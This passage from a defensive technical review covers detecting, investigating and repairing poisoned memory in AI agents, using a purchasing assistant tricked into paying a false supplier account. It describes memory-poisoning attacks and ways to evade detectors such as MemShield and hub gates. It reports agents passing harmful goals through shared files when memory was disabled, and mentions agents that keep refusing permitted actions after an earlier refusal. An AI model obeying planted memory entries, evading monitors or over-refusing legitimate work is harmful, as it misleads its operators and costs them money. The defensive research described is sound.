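All the detectors so far miss some attacks, which leaves open whether a better one could guarantee a limit on how often attacks succeed. Sharma argues, in the form of a theorem, that a false entry can get past any fixed filter that judges entries by their content alone. Such a filter uses a rule $f(m,q)$ that returns 1 to admit entry $m$ for question $q$ and 0 to reject it. Sharma assumes that for every question and every similarity threshold above zero, some fluent text has a vector at least that similar to the question's, and concludes that an attacker with unlimited computing power can always find an entry that passes the filter and makes the model repeat a false claim.

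As stated, the theorem is false. A filter that rejects everything is a fixed rule based on content, and no malicious entry passes it. Sharma's conditions don't require the filter to admit anything useful. Requiring it to admit at least some useful entries wouldn't be enough, because a filter could admit only the exact texts on an approved list. If the list contains no false entries, no attack gets through, but whoever approves the texts has to keep false ones out.

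The density assumption can't hold for every similarity threshold, since there are only finitely many texts of a given length and usually none will match the question's direction exactly. It is plausible for the thresholds that retrievers use. The proof also needs the text to be false. Sharma argues that adding a false claim to a long text barely moves its vector, but doesn't derive this for any real embedding model. The theorem is also stated for filters that test other properties, such as perplexity or banned words, but the density assumption concerns only similarity, and a text that passes a similarity threshold can still fail those filters.

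The result assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power, so it describes the worst case. It doesn't show how often a filter would stop an attacker who has ten attempts and doesn't know the rule. In practice, though, attackers may need very little computing power. In Sharma's tests, false policies written in ordinary business prose succeeded against a simple filter in all 15 scenarios.

A simpler argument reaches a similar conclusion without either assumption. Let $a$ be the note that gives Harrow Paper's account as 4471 and $b$ the same note with 9902. Either could be the true one. The filter receives the same text and the same question in either case, so its decision about each note doesn't depend on which is true. If it must always admit the true note, it must admit both $a$ and $b$, and one of them is false.

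Sharma's theorem doesn't cover CleanBase or the contradiction checks, because they compare entries with each other, but the simpler argument does. Suppose the memory lists Harrow Paper's bank account as 4471 and a new note gives 9902. Harrow Paper may have changed banks, or an attacker may have sent the e-mail. If the wording is the same in both cases, the store's contents are identical, and no calculation on them can tell the cases apart.

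## Watching who writes and what is retrieved

A log of writes and reads can separate cases that look identical in the store. It shows, for example, whether a clerk saved Harrow Paper's new account number or the agent saved it a minute after opening an unknown web page.

### What the log has to record

*MemPoison*'s way of auditing an agent's memory shows which records an operator needs. *MemPoison* (2026) combines the log of accepted writes with the set of entries retrieved for each prompt, and so finds the point at which a defence blocked or lost a poisoned entry. For the purchasing assistant, the log needs three kinds of record, joined by a session identifier:

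| Event | What to record | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Write | Writer, session, source, time, entry identifier, parent entries, accepted or rejected | Whether one account or source writes unusually often, and which entries arrived together |
| Read | User, session, time, query, identifiers of the returned entries with their ranks and scores | Which queries return an entry, and which entries it displaces |
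| Action | Session, time, tool, arguments such as the account number | What the agent did after reading the entry |

The read record should also include a few entries that ranked just below the cut-off. Without them, nobody can see that a new note has pushed the old Harrow Paper entry out of the results.

*MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for systems in which several agents share memory, records similar details for each write, including the writer, the route by which the content arrived and the parent entries. It assumes that nobody forges these details, which is reasonable only if the write service fills them in itself and sends them to a tamper-evident log. If a database is split across several servers, the operator also has to merge their logs, because an attacker can spread a burst of writes so that each server logs only one.

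### Retrieval without a tool call

Agent logs often contain only the agent's tool calls. Many systems search the memory before the model starts and paste the results into the prompt without a tool call, so these logs don't show the retrieval.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tested what a log of tool calls misses. The store held 30 harmless records and one poisoned rule that told the agent to e-mail material to an attacker. When software inserted the search results into the prompt, the attack succeeded in 33 of 40 trials with GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 with GPT-4o. The agent sometimes called a leftover search tool, which returned only a fixed acknowledgment, so no logged call retrieved the rule. A better detector can't recover the missing information from the same log, although it may still detect the e-mail.

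Agents made few retrieval calls in such tests because the researchers had kept the rule out of the store. Leong had earlier interpreted the low rate as a choice by the agents, which already had the rule in their prompt and didn't need to look it up, but a later experiment refuted this. With the same prompt each time, Gemini-2.5-Pro retrieved the rule in all 108 trials when the store contained it and in none of 108 when it didn't. GPT-4.1 had the same counts, though its log doesn't always show whether the retrieval finished before the agent drafted the e-mail.

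The purchasing assistant's retriever runs as soon as the clerk submits a request, so its read service has to write the read record. This needs no new technology. Leong notes that OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, already treats retrieval and memory operations as events separate from tool calls.

### Detecting a rise in the number of writes

The simplest measure is the number of writes per day. In the purchasing assistant, one service account writes everything, so the operator should count writes by the user whose session led to them and by source, such as the sender's e-mail domain.

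A fixed daily limit catches a sudden burst but misses a small rise that lasts for weeks. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess over several days:

$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+x_t-r),\qquad r=\frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_0}{\ln(\lambda_1/\lambda_0)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of writes on day $t$, $\lambda_0$ is the normal daily average and $\lambda_1$ is the higher average the operator wants to detect. The reference value $r$ lies between $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$. The sum grows on days with more than $r$ writes, shrinks on days with fewer, and triggers an alarm when it passes a threshold.

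For example, if an account normally makes 4 writes a day and the operator wants to notice a rise to 6, then $r=2/\ln 1.5\approx4.93$. With a threshold of 8 and exactly 6 writes a day, the sum grows by $6-r\approx1.07$ a day, reaches 7.5 after a week and triggers the alarm on the eighth day. A burst of 15 writes would trigger the alarm on the first day.

Honest use also causes alarms. If the account's daily writes follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 4, this CUSUM gives a false alarm roughly every five months. That is tolerable for one account, but 150 such accounts would produce about one false alarm a day.

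A patient attacker stays below the threshold. Suppose he adds one entry every second day, so the counts alternate between 4 and 5. The sum rises to 0.07 on days with 5 writes and falls back to zero the next day, while he plants 15 entries a month. If the counts also varied randomly, alarms would be somewhat more frequent than before the attack, but each would look like an ordinary false alarm. A lower reference value would detect him sooner but cause more false alarms. No setting helps against the false note about Harrow Paper, because planting it takes a single write.

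### Entries written together

Attackers who want to outnumber the correct entries in a prompt have to write several of their own. Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, look for signs of this in the metadata of the $k$ entries that a search returns. They compute three values between 0 and 1:

- the share of pairs of entries written within a set time of each other;
- one minus the number of different writers divided by $k$;
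- the largest share of entries with the same context tag, such as a session.

In the MemShield example, a user asks whether a vegan could eat a Reuben sandwich, which contains meat. Three of the four retrieved entries contain the false claim that a vegan could, and one writer added all three within four seconds in the same session. The fourth is an older definition. Three of the six pairs of entries are close in time, which gives 0.50. Two writers for four entries also give 0.50, and three entries from one session give 0.75. A formula with learned weights combines these values into a score of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so MemShield flags the results without reading their text.

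If the score is below the threshold, a language model judges each entry, and MemShield flags the results if any entry looks too suspicious. A method called split-conformal prediction sets the judge's threshold from $N$ harmless examples. It limits the false positive rate to

$$\alpha+\frac{1}{N+1}=0.05+\frac{1}{31}\approx0.082.$$

The guarantee covers only the judge and assumes that later harmless searches resemble the examples. The metadata check has its own false positives, since its threshold lets through only 95% of harmless results. Together, the two stages wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless results on average, and more than 10% in 23 of the 48 combinations of model, retriever and dataset. In their abstract for *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das nevertheless place the system within the bound of 0.082. They also mention 12 attacks, while the slides list two in the main tests and three further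 ways of evading detection.

The metadata check alone found 99% of the poisoned results, compared with 38% for the judge alone. The judge found none with Mistral-7B, because that model gave so many harmless entries a near-certain "yes" that the threshold rose to its maximum.

Deshmukh and colleagues also report 67.8% fewer calls to the judge than in a system that judges every entry. But two thirds of the test cases were poisoned, and the metadata check flags those without calling the judge. Harmless results that pass the check still go to the judge, one call per entry. In ordinary use, where almost all results are harmless, the reduction would probably be 5% or 6%. An operator could reasonably leave the judge out.

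Evasion lowers detection considerably. MemShield detected 73% of the attacks when the attacker switched between writers, 87% when they spread the writes over time, and 47% when they disguised all three signs. It does not cover a single poisoned entry because there is nothing to compare it with.

Agent memory also has a problem that a shared document collection may not, because genuine notes can share a writer, a time and a session. The purchasing assistant saves several notes at the end of each session, so a search for Harrow Paper could return four genuine notes from the same one. Their values would be 1, 0.75 and 1, all higher than in the sandwich example. For such a store, the operator should treat each note's outside source as its writer and relearn the weights from the assistant's own harmless searches.

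### Which queries return an entry

Some entries, called hubs, appear in the results of many unrelated queries. An attacker who creates a hub can influence many answers with one document. An operator can use the read log to count how many different queries returned each entry in the past week, then review the entries with the highest counts. Some will be harmless, such as a note about the firm's preferred currency.

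A store can also look for hubs before it accepts a document. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, describe a gate with 5,570 sample queries. For each new document $d$, it counts how many of these queries would return it:

$$\kappa(d)=\#\{i:\ E(d)\cdot q_i>\tau_i\}$$

Here $E(d)$ is the document's vector, $q_i$ is the vector of sample query $i$, and $\tau_i$ is the similarity a document needs to enter that query's results. The gate rejects documents whose count is unusually high.

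Pathak and Sharma designed the gate in earlier work and then showed how to get past it. They placed ten documents close to one target question. Each document matched too few sample queries to look like a hub, but together they filled an average of 9.96 of the top ten results. When the attack used ordinary prose, the language model Qwen2.5-7B repeated the planted claim for 88% of the target questions.

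The researchers argue that no check limited to new documents and sample queries can stop this attack, because a legitimate upload on a narrow subject can look the same, but their evidence does not fully support this claim. A trained classifier perfectly separated the attacks from natural groups of documents, including groups on niche topics. Its accuracy fell to chance only on groups that the researchers had moved to the same region as the attacks. How often real uploads fall in that region is unknown.

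Their alternative uses the read log and flags a query if two things are true:

1. New documents dominate its results.
2. Few other queries retrieve the same documents.

People who search for a new topic usually phrase their questions in several ways, while planted documents serve one target. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 legitimate uploads, this detector found every attack at a false positive rate of 1%.

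Pathak and Sharma list several ways to evade the detector. The attacker can target popular questions, spread the documents over a few questions, add them slowly until the early ones no longer count as new, or send fake queries. Fake queries would be harder to use if the detector counted different users instead of different queries. The detector also suits a busy public collection better than the purchasing assistant, where a genuine new supplier can look like an attack because the entry is new and perhaps only one clerk's payment request retrieves it.

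Ranks are more useful here. Suppose the entry ending in 4471 came first in every search for Harrow Paper's bank details from March to May, and then a note from June outranks it the first time the note appears. The software can hold the payment until someone has checked the new note. A genuine change of bank would trigger the same check, but the firm should call the supplier in that case anyway.

Thornton suggests comparing how often sensitive and harmless queries retrieve an entry:

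$$\mathrm{QPD}(d)=\frac{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)}{f_{\text{sensitive}}(d)+f_{\text{benign}}(d)}$$

A value near 1 means that almost only sensitive queries retrieve the document. That is suspicious for instructions for bypassing a login, but normal for a supplier's bank details, which only payment requests should retrieve. Thornton also describes an alarm for entries that are suddenly retrieved often after a long period without use, but did not test it.

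Pairs of entries can be suspicious too. Thornton's attack needs two documents in the same prompt, and *DriftGuard* (2026) cites another attack, MemCollusion, that assembles harmful content from fragments that look innocent separately. An operator can count how often two entries are retrieved together and compare that with the rate expected if they were retrieved independently. Genuine notes about the same supplier are also retrieved together, so the count is most informative for pairs with no common subject or source.

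Past queries can also help judge an entry before the store saves it. *MEMSAD* (2026) scores each candidate by combining its highest similarity to any recent query with its average similarity to all of them, and rejects the candidate if the score is unusually high. The developers acknowledge that a colluding user can weaken the guarantee by putting unusual queries into the history. A genuine correction to a frequently used entry also resembles past queries, so a high score for bank details should lead to a review rather than a rejection.

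### Decoy entries

A decoy is an entry that no legitimate task needs. The firm could add a fictitious supplier, Larkmoor Bindings, with an account number that belongs to nobody. Clerks have no reason to look up this supplier, so a request for it suggests someone is exploring the store.

Similarity search complicates this, because a query for a real bookbinding supplier may return the decoy as a near match. Before using a decoy, the operator should test it against past queries and reword it if any of them return it. The read service should detect the decoy's identifier, keep the decoy out of the prompt and raise an alarm. An intruder who copies the database directly bypasses the read service, so the database needs its own record of reads.

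Decoys mainly detect people who search through a store or copy it. They don't detect the web page that plants Harrow Paper's false account number, since the page's author never reads the memory. There appear to be no published detection rates for decoys in agent memory, so operators would have to test them on their own store.

### Retrieving a fact and then sending it

A monitor can look at what the agent does after a read, instead of looking for unusual reads. Leong studied this approach in work previously titled *Forensic Trajectory Signatures*. In the attack Leong studied, the agent stores a rule from a document, retrieves it in a later session and e-mails material to an outside address. The monitor sees the names, order and times of the tool calls, but not their contents.

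In the first results, from 2,520 runs with nine models, a single rule flagged any session in which the agent retrieved a memory before sending an e-mail. It caught 1,879 of the 1,919 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 40 of the 601 that failed. A classifier with 19 features did slightly better, but the runs contained only 22 combinations of feature values, and a simple table of those combinations did as well as the classifier.

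Leong then tested whether an attack could succeed without the pattern. The pattern appeared in all 289 eligible successful attacks, across 87 scenarios and four models. The agents looked up memories by exact name or by similarity, and sent the material by e-mail or by sharing a document. Leong acknowledges that this result follows almost directly from the setup, because the agent could get the attacker's address only through a logged retrieval. The target registered in advance was to show that exceptions occur less than 10% of the time, but none of the eight groups of tests had enough separate scenarios to do so.

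The comparison with failed attacks had left out ordinary work, the most important case. Harmless tasks often require an agent to look something up and then send a message. In a test with 13 models and 4,160 runs, the false positive rate was between 24.7% and 57.6%. If 1% of sessions are attacks, at most 3.85% of the alarms would be real. The pattern also didn't indicate whether an attack worked, since some models showed it every time but never completed the attack.

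An earlier version recommended the pattern as a first filter, followed by a check on the recipient. Leong withdrew that recommendation and now concludes that the pattern can't serve as a detector. A rule against unfamiliar recipients flagged all 129 legitimate e-mails to outside business contacts, and the rule and the pattern combined still flagged 45%. Leong also withdrew the results for several newer models because they couldn't be reproduced from the released files.

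The purchasing assistant retrieves an account number before each correct payment, so an alarm on "retrieve, then pay" would go off for every invoice. The order of events also doesn't prove that the agent used what it retrieved. To link a payment to a retrieval, the monitor has to compare the account number in the payment with the retrieved entries, so the log needs tool arguments and entry identifiers.

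A stronger test reruns the task without one of the entries. If the payment then goes to a different account, that entry influenced the first result. *MemPoison* uses reruns in its audit, and *DriftGuard* aims to measure each memory's causal contribution while the agent is in use. Each rerun requires at least one more model call, so a firm could reserve reruns for payments to a new account.

### Attacks that wait

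Even a good check on each step can miss an attack in which no single step looks wrong. In an article republished by Stuff, a computer scientist at the University of Regina describes work with Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary in which they simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory. The attacks fell into four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift.

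Evaluations that examined one step at a time could miss slow drift and backdoor triggers until their effects appeared in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more suspicious at one stage, less suspicious at the next, and then succeeded. The article gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that the problem exists but not of how large it is.

Slow drift in the purchasing assistant might begin with a note that Harrow Paper's staff prefer e-mail to phone calls. A later note says a clerk accepted a new delivery address by e-mail, and another says e-mail is enough for routine changes to supplier records. Each note is plausible, but together they lead the agent to skip the phone call when the new account number arrives. A reviewer is more likely to notice this by reading all the changes to Harrow Paper's records in order.

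An evaluation that ends with the first conversation may also count a delayed attack as failed. *Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which a document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a false memory about its user. The memory can have no effect at first and then affect several later conversations.

Delays also defeat monitors that keep only recent history. A CUSUM returns to zero during a quiet period, and a detector that examines only new entries skips a note once it passes the age limit. The operator should also record when each entry is first used for a sensitive action and treat that first use as a reason for review, however old the entry is. The write record has to last at least as long as the entry and anything derived from it. If the firm deletes its logs after 90 days, a false note from June can trigger a payment in October, after the record of its source web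 page is gone.

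## From alarm to recovery

When the tag on the Harrow Paper entry fails, the stored bytes, the key, or the way the software encodes the entry has changed. Harmless but unusual wording can't cause this failure. The firm still has to find out whether an intruder, a migration or a lost key caused it. A statistical flag is much weaker evidence and only a reason to look at the entry, because fewer than one in a hundred documents flagged in the test of CleanBase on Natural Questions was poisoned.

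NIST, the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes adverse events from incidents. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) defines an adverse event as any observable occurrence in a computer system that has a negative consequence, whatever its cause. An incident jeopardises the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information without lawful authority, or breaks a law or security policy. A botched migration that invalidates 5,000 tags is therefore an adverse event, while an intruder's edit is an incident. The false note from the web page is harder to classify, because the write service had permission to save it. But the attacker had no authority over the firm's payment data, so the firm should treat the note as an incident once it has confirmed that the claim is false.

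### What each alarm should trigger

The following table is a starting point for the purchasing assistant. The automatic actions are stricter for alarms that are unlikely to be false.

| Alarm | First check | Automatic action | Who is called |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry's tag fails | Do other entries with the same key and format pass? | Withhold the entry, hold payments that need it, save a copy | Security staff on call, at once |
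| Many tags fail together | Was there a migration, key change or software release? | Hold all payments, answer only from entries that pass | Database engineer and security staff, at once |
| The service that checks tags doesn't respond | Is it down for everyone? | Hold all payments and retry | Engineer on call; security if nobody can explain the outage |
| The log's root is older than the outside copy or conflicts with it | Did staff restore a backup? | Stop writes, hold all payments | Head of security, at once |
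| A tag is valid, but the write service has no record of the write | Does the key service show a matching request? | Suspend the key, hold all payments | Head of security, at once |
| A vector doesn't match its text | Did the embedding model or its settings change? | Keep the old vector as evidence, search with a recomputed one | Machine-learning engineer; security if nothing changed |
| A new entry contradicts confirmed bank details | What does the supplier say on a known phone number? | Hold payments to both accounts | Purchasing clerk; security if the supplier denies the change |
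| Someone retrieves a decoy | Which user and which query? | Block further searches in that session | Security staff on call |
| A detector flags a cluster or a burst of writes | Who wrote the entries, and from which source? | Bar the entries from sensitive actions until review | Owner of the data, next working day |

The type of alarm also suggests what access the attacker has. An intruder whose edit fails the tag check probably lacks the signing key, so changing the database password is more urgent than changing the key. A valid tag without a matching write record suggests that somebody has the key or can use it.

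People also need to know who may act on an alarm. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, gives an example. An incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and taking a model offline, and engineers carry out both decisions. Legal staff are accountable for public statements. The example has no finance role, though CoSAI advises organisations to adapt it. For the purchasing assistant, someone in finance needs the authority to stop payments at night and call the bank without waiting for the commander.

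### Should the agent keep reading?

The read service should always withhold an entry that has failed its check. The operator has to decide whether the agent may continue without it. The operator also has to decide whether the system should accept unchecked entries (fail open) or refuse them (fail closed) when the check can't run, for instance because the key service is down.

Suppose a share $p$ of failures comes from tampering, acting on a tampered entry costs $L$, and stopping costs $D$. Stopping is cheaper on average if

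$$pL>D.$$

If only one failure in a hundred is an attack and a false payment costs €20,000, continuing costs €200 on average. A phone call to the supplier costs €15 in staff time, so the firm should stop the payment even though 99 of 100 failures are harmless. But a wrong answer about Harrow Paper's opening hours might waste €50 of somebody's time, or 50 cents on average, so the agent can continue with the entries that pass.

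This calculation treats $p$ as fixed, but an attacker can exploit either policy. If the read service fails open, he can overload the key service and then insert account number 9902 while nobody checks tags. If the whole assistant stops whenever one check fails, he can shut it down by damaging a single tag. The firm can limit both risks by stopping only the actions that depend on the missing check. During an outage, the agent could still answer questions from copies that the read service verified earlier, but not release payments, since those copies may be out of date.

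A system can also fail open in a less obvious place, such as its handling of timeouts. *MemLineage* drops entries with invalid signatures and records the failure, but when the model that scores links between entries times out, the software gives the affected link a low weight. The developers describe this as the safe choice, but a low weight can make an entry from an untrusted source count as trusted. It would be safer to treat a missing score as a weight of 1.

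### Preserving the evidence

Once someone confirms an alarm, there is a strong temptation to delete the entry. Deleting it first would destroy the best record of how it got there. Holding payments destroys nothing, so the software can do that straight away while staff copy:

- the entry with its text, vector, metadata, tag and key identifier;
- the write, read and action records of every session that used it;
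- the latest signed root and the copy kept outside the store;
- the session in which the agent read the web page, and the page itself, which the attacker may soon change;
- the versions of the language model, the embedding model and the system prompt.

They should hash this copy and keep the hash in an account the investigators can't alter. The copy will contain personal data and a working attack, so few people should have access to it, and no agent should be able to search it.

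Background jobs can destroy evidence too, so the firm should pause those that merge notes, remove duplicates, expire old entries and delete logs. During a key change, it should also pause the job that computes new tags, because that job overwrites the old ones.

### Quarantine and containment

Quarantine keeps the entry for investigators but blocks its retrieval. The block has to cover every way of reading the store, including direct look-ups and the job that writes summaries. If that job can still read the false Harrow Paper note, it may copy the claim into next week's summary, which is not quarantined.

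Next, the firm stops the source of the planted entry from adding more. If an employee's account wrote it, the firm suspends the account. If it came from a web page, the firm blocks the page and stops the agent from saving anything it reads on unfamiliar sites. Replacing the signing key wouldn't help in that case, because the attacker never had it. If someone has stolen the key, the firm immediately stops accepting it.

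The firm should also restrict the agent, since nobody knows yet how many other entries are affected. The purchasing assistant could keep answering questions and drafting payments while a person releases each payment. It should also lose access to shared files. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave agents harmful goals through the system prompt. When the researchers switched off the memory interface, some of the agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files.

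The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), a guide to preparing for such situations, pairs observability with controllability and analyses RAG as a representative case. For the purchasing assistant, controllability means being able to turn off payments without turning off everything else, and the firm has to build that switch before an incident.

### Finding the first bad write

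The entry that raised the alarm may derive from an earlier one. If a clerk notices the false number in a monthly summary, the investigator follows the lineage back from the summary to the notes behind it, then to the web page. She should then search for other entries from the same page, sender or session, because an attacker may have planted more than one.

If an intruder edited the database directly, there is no write record. The read log gives the last time the entry passed its check and the first time it failed, and the edit happened in between. For an entry that nobody reads, nightly snapshots can help narrow down when the edit happened. With 40 snapshots, the investigator starts with the middle one and keeps halving the interval, which takes at most six checks. This works only if the damage stayed in place once it appeared. She can use signed roots to check which snapshots are genuine.

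When lineage is missing, an investigator has to work backwards from a wrong answer. RAGForensics traces poisoned texts this way, and Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence that the approach can work for document collections that don't change. Tracing is harder in an agent's memory, because the entries that produced the answer may have since been merged or rewritten.

### Following the entry forward

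From the first bad write, the investigator follows the lineage in the other direction to see what the entry influenced. She needs to check:

- **Derived entries.** These include summaries, notes about completed payments, and procedures that the agent learned from those payments.
- **Sessions.** The read log lists every session in which the entry or one of its descendants reached the prompt.
- **Replicas and search indexes.** A deletion on the main server may not have reached the copies that answer queries.
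- **Caches.** Some systems save the model's internal state so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that this state can carry information from the context in which the model produced it, so the firm should discard any state computed while the false note was in the prompt.
- **Backups.** The firm should mark the affected ones so that nobody restores the false note next year.
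- **Actions.** Payments, e-mails and changes to other systems remain in effect after the firm has repaired the memory.

Removing only the original entry leaves much of the damage in place. Lin and colleagues studied agents that learned new skills from earlier ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. For this second test, the researchers gave the procedure perfect knowledge of the descendants (an oracle), which an operator wouldn't have.

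### Forty days in the Harrow Paper memory

Suppose the purchasing assistant has tags, a log, lineage records and nightly snapshots, but no gate that checks payments. Its history looks like this:

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 June | The agent reads the attacker's web page, saves "Harrow Paper: new account, ending 9902" and retires the entry with 4471 |
| 8 | 8 June | The weekly supplier summary repeats the new number |
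| 15 | 15 June | The agent pays €6,200 to 9902 and saves a note that the payment went through |
| 18 | 18 June | A contact at Harrow Paper asks the firm to erase her phone number, and it does |
| 30 | 30 June | The monthly summary states, "Harrow Paper changed banks in June, and the new details work" |
| 33 | 3 July | The agent pays another €5,800 to 9902 and saves a second payment note |
| 40 | 10 July | Harrow Paper calls about two unpaid invoices |

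The assistant writes 200 entries a day, so it has written 8,000 since the start of June. Five of them contain the false claim: the original note, the two summaries and the two payment notes. The lineage records count everything in the prompt as an influence, so they link the original note to 310 later entries, mostly because the weekly summary was in the assistant's prompt while it wrote about other suppliers.

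| Repair | Entries with the false claim still in use | Other entries unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the note of 1 June | 4 | 0 |
| Delete every entry that contains "9902" | 1 | 0 |
| Restore the snapshot of 31 May | 0 | 7,995 |
| Quarantine the note and the 310 linked entries | 0 | 306, until review |

After the narrowest deletion, the agent would retrieve the weekly summary or a payment note at the next payment request and send the money to 9902 again. Deleting the entries found by searching for 9902 would miss the monthly summary, which doesn't contain the number. The agent could later conclude from that summary that somebody has already checked the new account. Both deletions also leave Harrow Paper with no active account number, because the entry with 4471 is still marked as outdated.

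Restoring the snapshot brings back 4471 and removes the false claim everywhere in the live memory. It also discards six weeks of work on other suppliers, so agents would pay the old account of any supplier that genuinely changed banks in that time. And it brings back the phone number that the firm erased on 18 June.

When only one note is poisoned and the lineage records are good, quarantining the linked entries is the best option. The firm confirms 4471 with the supplier by phone and puts that entry back into use. It rewrites the weekly and monthly summaries from clean notes. A reviewer can probably release most of the other 306 entries quickly, because they concern other suppliers.

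A full restore makes more sense when the firm can't tell which entries to trust, for instance because a thief had the signing key or nobody recorded lineage. The firm can then review the writes made after the backup and bring back those it can confirm from another source. A full restore is rarely necessary if the intruder had only the database password, because the tags, the log and the version map show which entries he changed, deleted or replaced with older ones, so the firm can repair just those.

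None of these repairs recovers the €12,000. The firm should call its bank on 10 July before doing anything to the memory, because payments become harder to recall with time and the first one left 25 days earlier. It should also check whether the agent copied 9902 anywhere else. If the accounting system now contains the number and the assistant imports supplier data from it every night, the false account will be back in memory the next morning.

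### What a restored memory has to respect

Lin and colleagues define a correct rollback, in the sense of a repair, by

$$L(\mathrm{rollback}(M_t,t_0))=P_t(L(M_{t_0})).$$

$M_t$ is the memory today, and $M_{t_0}$ is the memory at the time of the snapshot. $L$ selects the live part, which the agent can search, and $P_t$ applies today's deletions and access rules. The restored memory should therefore match the old one except for whatever the firm has since erased or restricted. In the example, the entries of 31 May are restored without the contact's phone number.

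When the firm restores the live memory from a snapshot, it should keep the current log. The write service should append the restoration to that log as new, signed writes that record who approved it and which snapshot it used. If the firm also restored the old log, its read service would rightly report a rollback attack.

Memory products differ in how well they support recovery. According to Lin and colleagues, the published description of MemOS includes version records, snapshots and rollback, while Mem0's doesn't specify a rollback procedure. They also cite OWASP Agent Memory Guard, open software with integrity checks and snapshots, as an industry reference. Operators should test a restore before an incident, because a description doesn't show whether derived entries and search indexes will be restored correctly.

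### How much a careful deletion costs

How many entries a repair removes depends on how the agent wrote them. The LinEra system treats every source the agent could see when writing an entry as an influence on it. Deleting a source makes the protected contents of all its recorded descendants unreadable. Lin and colleagues report a test on ten long conversations in which they deleted 1% of the turns. F1 measures how well the answers match the reference answers, out of 100.

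| What the agent summarised | Derived memories erased | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sessions | 73.0% | 27.8 | 13.8 |
| Windows of four turns | 3.8% | 31.8 | 30.7 |

A summary of a whole session depends on every turn in it, so deleting a few turns affects most of the summaries. The scores were measured before the system wrote new summaries, so some of the loss would be temporary, but the difference is still large enough to influence how a memory is designed. If the purchasing assistant wrote one summary per supplier instead of one for all suppliers, the false Harrow Paper note would have far fewer descendants. Investigators also can't read text that LinEra has erased, even with the current keys, so they have to copy the evidence before deletion.

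Other designs try to keep more of the later work. Lin and colleagues describe one that traces which actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest. It improved immediate recovery and cost, but some faults came back. Another design returns to a clean point and replays the later steps without the deleted material. This works only if the replay behaves like the original run, which is hard to guarantee when an agent uses live websites and a language model that changes.

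A third system, ChronoMem, restores whole snapshots and tests whether the agent then behaves as it did when the snapshot was taken. It doesn't try to undo actions outside the memory. MemSecBench, a benchmark for selective repair, starts each repair from the state just after the poisoned write and tests the agent's actions in a separate branch. The state being repaired therefore contains no notes that the agent saved after acting on the poison, such as the two payment notes. Repair would probably look more successful in this test than it would on day 40.

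### Checking that the claim is gone

An empty search result doesn't prove that a deletion worked. Lin and colleagues list the places where traces can survive: conversation logs, summaries, vector indexes, lessons the agent has drawn, shared stores and audit records. They define verified forgetting as a limit on how often the deleted content reappears:

$$\Pr_{q\sim Q_X}\big[\mathrm{Expose}_X(q,F_X(M_t))=1\big]\le\varepsilon$$

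Here $X$ is the deleted content, $F_X(M_t)$ is the memory after the deletion, and $Q_X$ is a set of test questions with the probability of asking each one. Expose is 1 when the answer reveals $X$. Before the test, the operator has to choose the limit $\varepsilon$, the questions and the permitted ways of reading the memory.

For Harrow Paper, the questions could include direct and reworded requests for the account number, questions about related suppliers, and multi-turn conversations. If 300 questions drawn at random from this set never produce 9902, then the true rate at which such questions produce it is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. This result applies only to the kinds of questions in the set.

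The firm should run the same questions on a copy of the memory from before the deletion. If the answers don't include 9902 there either, the test can't detect the problem. AfterDeleteBench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues describe, adds a second comparison, with an agent that never saw the content, to show how much of the remaining exposure comes from the old memory. A small difference between the agents doesn't make a high rate acceptable, since both might produce the false number after reading the same web page.

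MemCut, another benchmark in the survey, tests deletions both through ordinary retrieval and by giving a model the surviving entries directly. A deletion can pass the retrieval test just because the search no longer ranks the remaining traces highly, and later entries or a different question could bring them back. The firm should therefore also give the surviving Harrow Paper entries to a reviewer and ask whether they still suggest a new account.

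Further tests should run in later sessions, after the summary job has run, to check whether the agent saves the claim again or retrieves it through a tool. A repair can also make the agent too cautious. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent may keep refusing a permitted action because it remembers an earlier refusal. A note such as "don't pay Harrow Paper, account under investigation" could block genuine payments for months, so the final test should check that a payment to 4471 goes through.

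### Recovering the payment itself

*MemLineage* tests a narrower kind of recovery, in which the agent finishes its task after the gate has stopped an attack. It runs the six banking cases with an ordinary agent and the benchmark's standard attack, in addition to the test with a deliberately vulnerable agent.

| Response | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed | Blocked calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
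| No defence | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 | – |
| Refuse the payment | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | – |
| Remove the untrusted text and try again | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5.17 |
| Replace the attacker's value with a trusted one | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 0.33 |

Replacing the value worked best, but by only one case. The figure for refusal is also uncertain, because the paper's discussion gives two completed tasks instead of four for the same run. The high number of blocked calls for the third response is a clearer result, and it matches the test with the vulnerable agent.

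The developers also tested the replacement rule on four scripted payments. The software replaced the attacker's values when a trusted bill supplied the correct ones, and refused the payment when the only evidence came from outside. The audit record names the rejected source and the trusted one, which gives an investigator a good place to start.

These tests repair a payment but leave the poisoned entry in memory, where the next request may retrieve it. If Harrow Paper really has changed banks, automatic replacement would also send the payment to the old account without anybody noticing. The software should tell the clerk about every replacement and open a case for the entry that triggered it.

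### Using the published guidance

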